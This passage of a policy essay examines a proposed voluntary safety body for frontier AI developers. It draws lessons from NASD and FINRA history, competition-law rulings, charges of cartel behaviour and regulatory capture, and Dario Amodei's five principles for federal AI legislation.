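A voluntary body therefore depends more on good inspections than a compulsory one does. It could also ask each member to pay a large deposit when it joins, which it would lose if it broke the rules or left early. Developers that were serious about binding themselves could do this without waiting for Congress, although small companies would have to be able to afford the deposit.

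The government could also make membership more valuable without making it compulsory. The NASD's early members could buy securities more cheaply, and the government could similarly give the Authority's members easier access to federal contracts. But the more valuable membership is, the more harm the Authority can do by unfairly excluding a company.

### What went wrong at the NASD

The NASD did not always protect the public from its members, even with a law and a regulator behind it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined share prices on Nasdaq, which the NASD ran. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares in the study they almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The extra 12.5 cents cost an investor who bought and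 then sold 1,000 shares $125.

The SEC investigated the NASD and censured it in 1996 for failing to police the market. The SEC found that dealers had too much influence over the association. The NASD agreed to spend another $100m over five years on supervising its market, and it separated its regulatory work from running Nasdaq.

This is a warning for the Authority, since a body with strong formal powers can still be reluctant to use them against the firms that dominate it. Christie and Schultz could expose the problem because they had the dealers' prices. If the Authority kept its test results and incident reports confidential, outside researchers could not check its work in the same way.

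Government supervision doesn't always work either. Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a FINRA member, ran one of the largest frauds in history. The SEC received repeated warnings about him but did not uncover the fraud until he confessed. A regulator above the Authority would add a second chance of catching a failure, but it could still miss one.

### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote on 13 September that he did not object to safety rules and that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

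Gomez's later conduct supports his claim that he accepts safety rules. In November Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. Cohere made these promises alongside two of the companies it had accused, though the call does not settle how anyone would enforce them.

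The developers planning the Authority could reply that they mean to start with the most capable models, which pose the most risk. That would spare most small companies at first, but it would leave open Gomez's question about who writes the rules. A company that will have to follow the standards in three years has a legitimate interest in what they require. Some people in the industry also worry that the Authority could become a barrier to new competitors, especially open-weight developers.

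The charge is more serious because the leaders of all three companies have also supported slowing AI development. An agreement among the market leaders to release products more slowly would directly reduce competition, even if they made it for good reasons, while a common test for dangerous abilities need not reduce it much.

### What competition law allows

American competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often accept common safety standards if the benefits are real and the process is fair to competitors. They are much stricter when competitors agree on prices or output.

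A sincere concern for safety is not enough to justify such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition and that a private group could not decide competition was too dangerous.

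Under this approach, AI developers could probably agree to use the same test for help with biological weapons. Agreeing not to train a larger model before June would be much riskier. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Government supervision can protect an industry body's rules from competition law, as two Supreme Court rulings on the New York Stock Exchange show. In 1963, the court held that the exchange had broken competition law by ordering its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas firms without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. But in 1975 it allowed the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them.

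Without federal oversight, the Authority would have less power and less legal protection. If it expelled a developer and customers then dropped that developer, the developer could sue, and the Authority could not point to a regulator that had approved the decision. Fear of such lawsuits could make it reluctant to punish anyone.

Congress could exempt the Authority from competition law, but the history of fixed commissions at the New York Stock Exchange is a reason to keep any exemption narrow. Members of the exchange had charged fixed commissions since the eighteenth century. The SEC knew that investors paid more than they would have in a competitive market, but it tolerated the practice for about four decades before ending it in 1975. An exemption for AI developers could cover incident reports, shared tests and delays in response to a specified danger. It could exclude agreements on prices,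 require a public agency to approve each delay, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

### Speed, expertise and regulatory capture

The companies' best argument for acting alone is speed. They hoped to open the Authority within about six months of Hassabis's proposal, while the White House's draft order had stalled and Congress had passed no comparable law. The companies have engineers who understand the newest models, and a private body can pay them more than a government agency can. The Authority could also revise a test as soon as a new model made it useless, without federal rule-making.

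These are advantages, though an organisation can open quickly and still take years to become useful. One person who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body. The Authority would add much more to the Forum's work by testing models or holding members to their promises than by writing more guidance.

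Critics also suspect that leading companies want safety rules because the rules would help them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or a few firms in it, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's support for state regulation months before Hassabis proposed the Authority, but his charge applies to this plan too.

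Karpf (2026), whose politics are very different from Sacks's, also distrusts Anthropic's motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was winning it and preparing to go public. Unlike Sacks, who wanted fewer rules, Karpf wants rules but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Sacks's charge is in one respect stronger against a private body than against a law. A company that wants to capture a government agency has to persuade officials who answer to someone else, whereas the Authority's founders would control it from the start if they held the deciding votes.

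But a company can profit from a good rule. If the law requires every developer to have a large safety team, a developer that already has one gains, and the public may gain too. The Authority's design would be better evidence of regulatory capture than its founders' motives. The charge of capture is weak if outsiders hold most of the votes, the founders' own models face the hardest tests, and small companies can appeal to someone independent. The founders had announced none of these protections by the end of September.

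### Amodei's call for legislation

Amodei himself does not think voluntary promises are enough. On 30 November 2026 he asked Congress for a law covering every frontier developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of a model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before they released it.
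2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Every developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
5. Developers could not keep making models more capable unless their safeguards improved as well.

Amodei welcomed voluntary efforts such as the White House Accord but argued that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

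Anthropic's own plans illustrate the problem. It intends to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. This may just be a small first trial, but Anthropic could also wait longer if the law made its competitors wait too. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is some evidence that it will sacrifice speed for safety, though a short delay is easier for a company in the lead than for one that is behind.

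A federal law along these lines would set a minimum, and states could be stricter. Developers who complied with it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. This matters for the Authority too, because a developer might otherwise join mainly to have a defence in court.

Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei answers that tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment would protect the American lead and give developers time to be careful. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a law, but the White House could resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*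 (Stanton, 2026).

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

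A more practical objection is that companies could meet the law's wording without serving its purpose. thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but does not see how to specify them in a way that would stop an unwilling developer from gaming them. He also notes that the major developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

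The Authority could be one of the licensed testers in Amodei's scheme. To give it powers like FINRA's, Congress would have to require every developer of sufficiently capable models to join, let the Authority punish members that break its rules, and assign a public agency to approve those rules and hear appeals.

That agency would have to actively supervise the Authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't exercise government power without supervision. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but some of the Authority's planners think it is short of resources. If they are right, Congress would have to strengthen it before it could judge whether the Authority was testing models properly.
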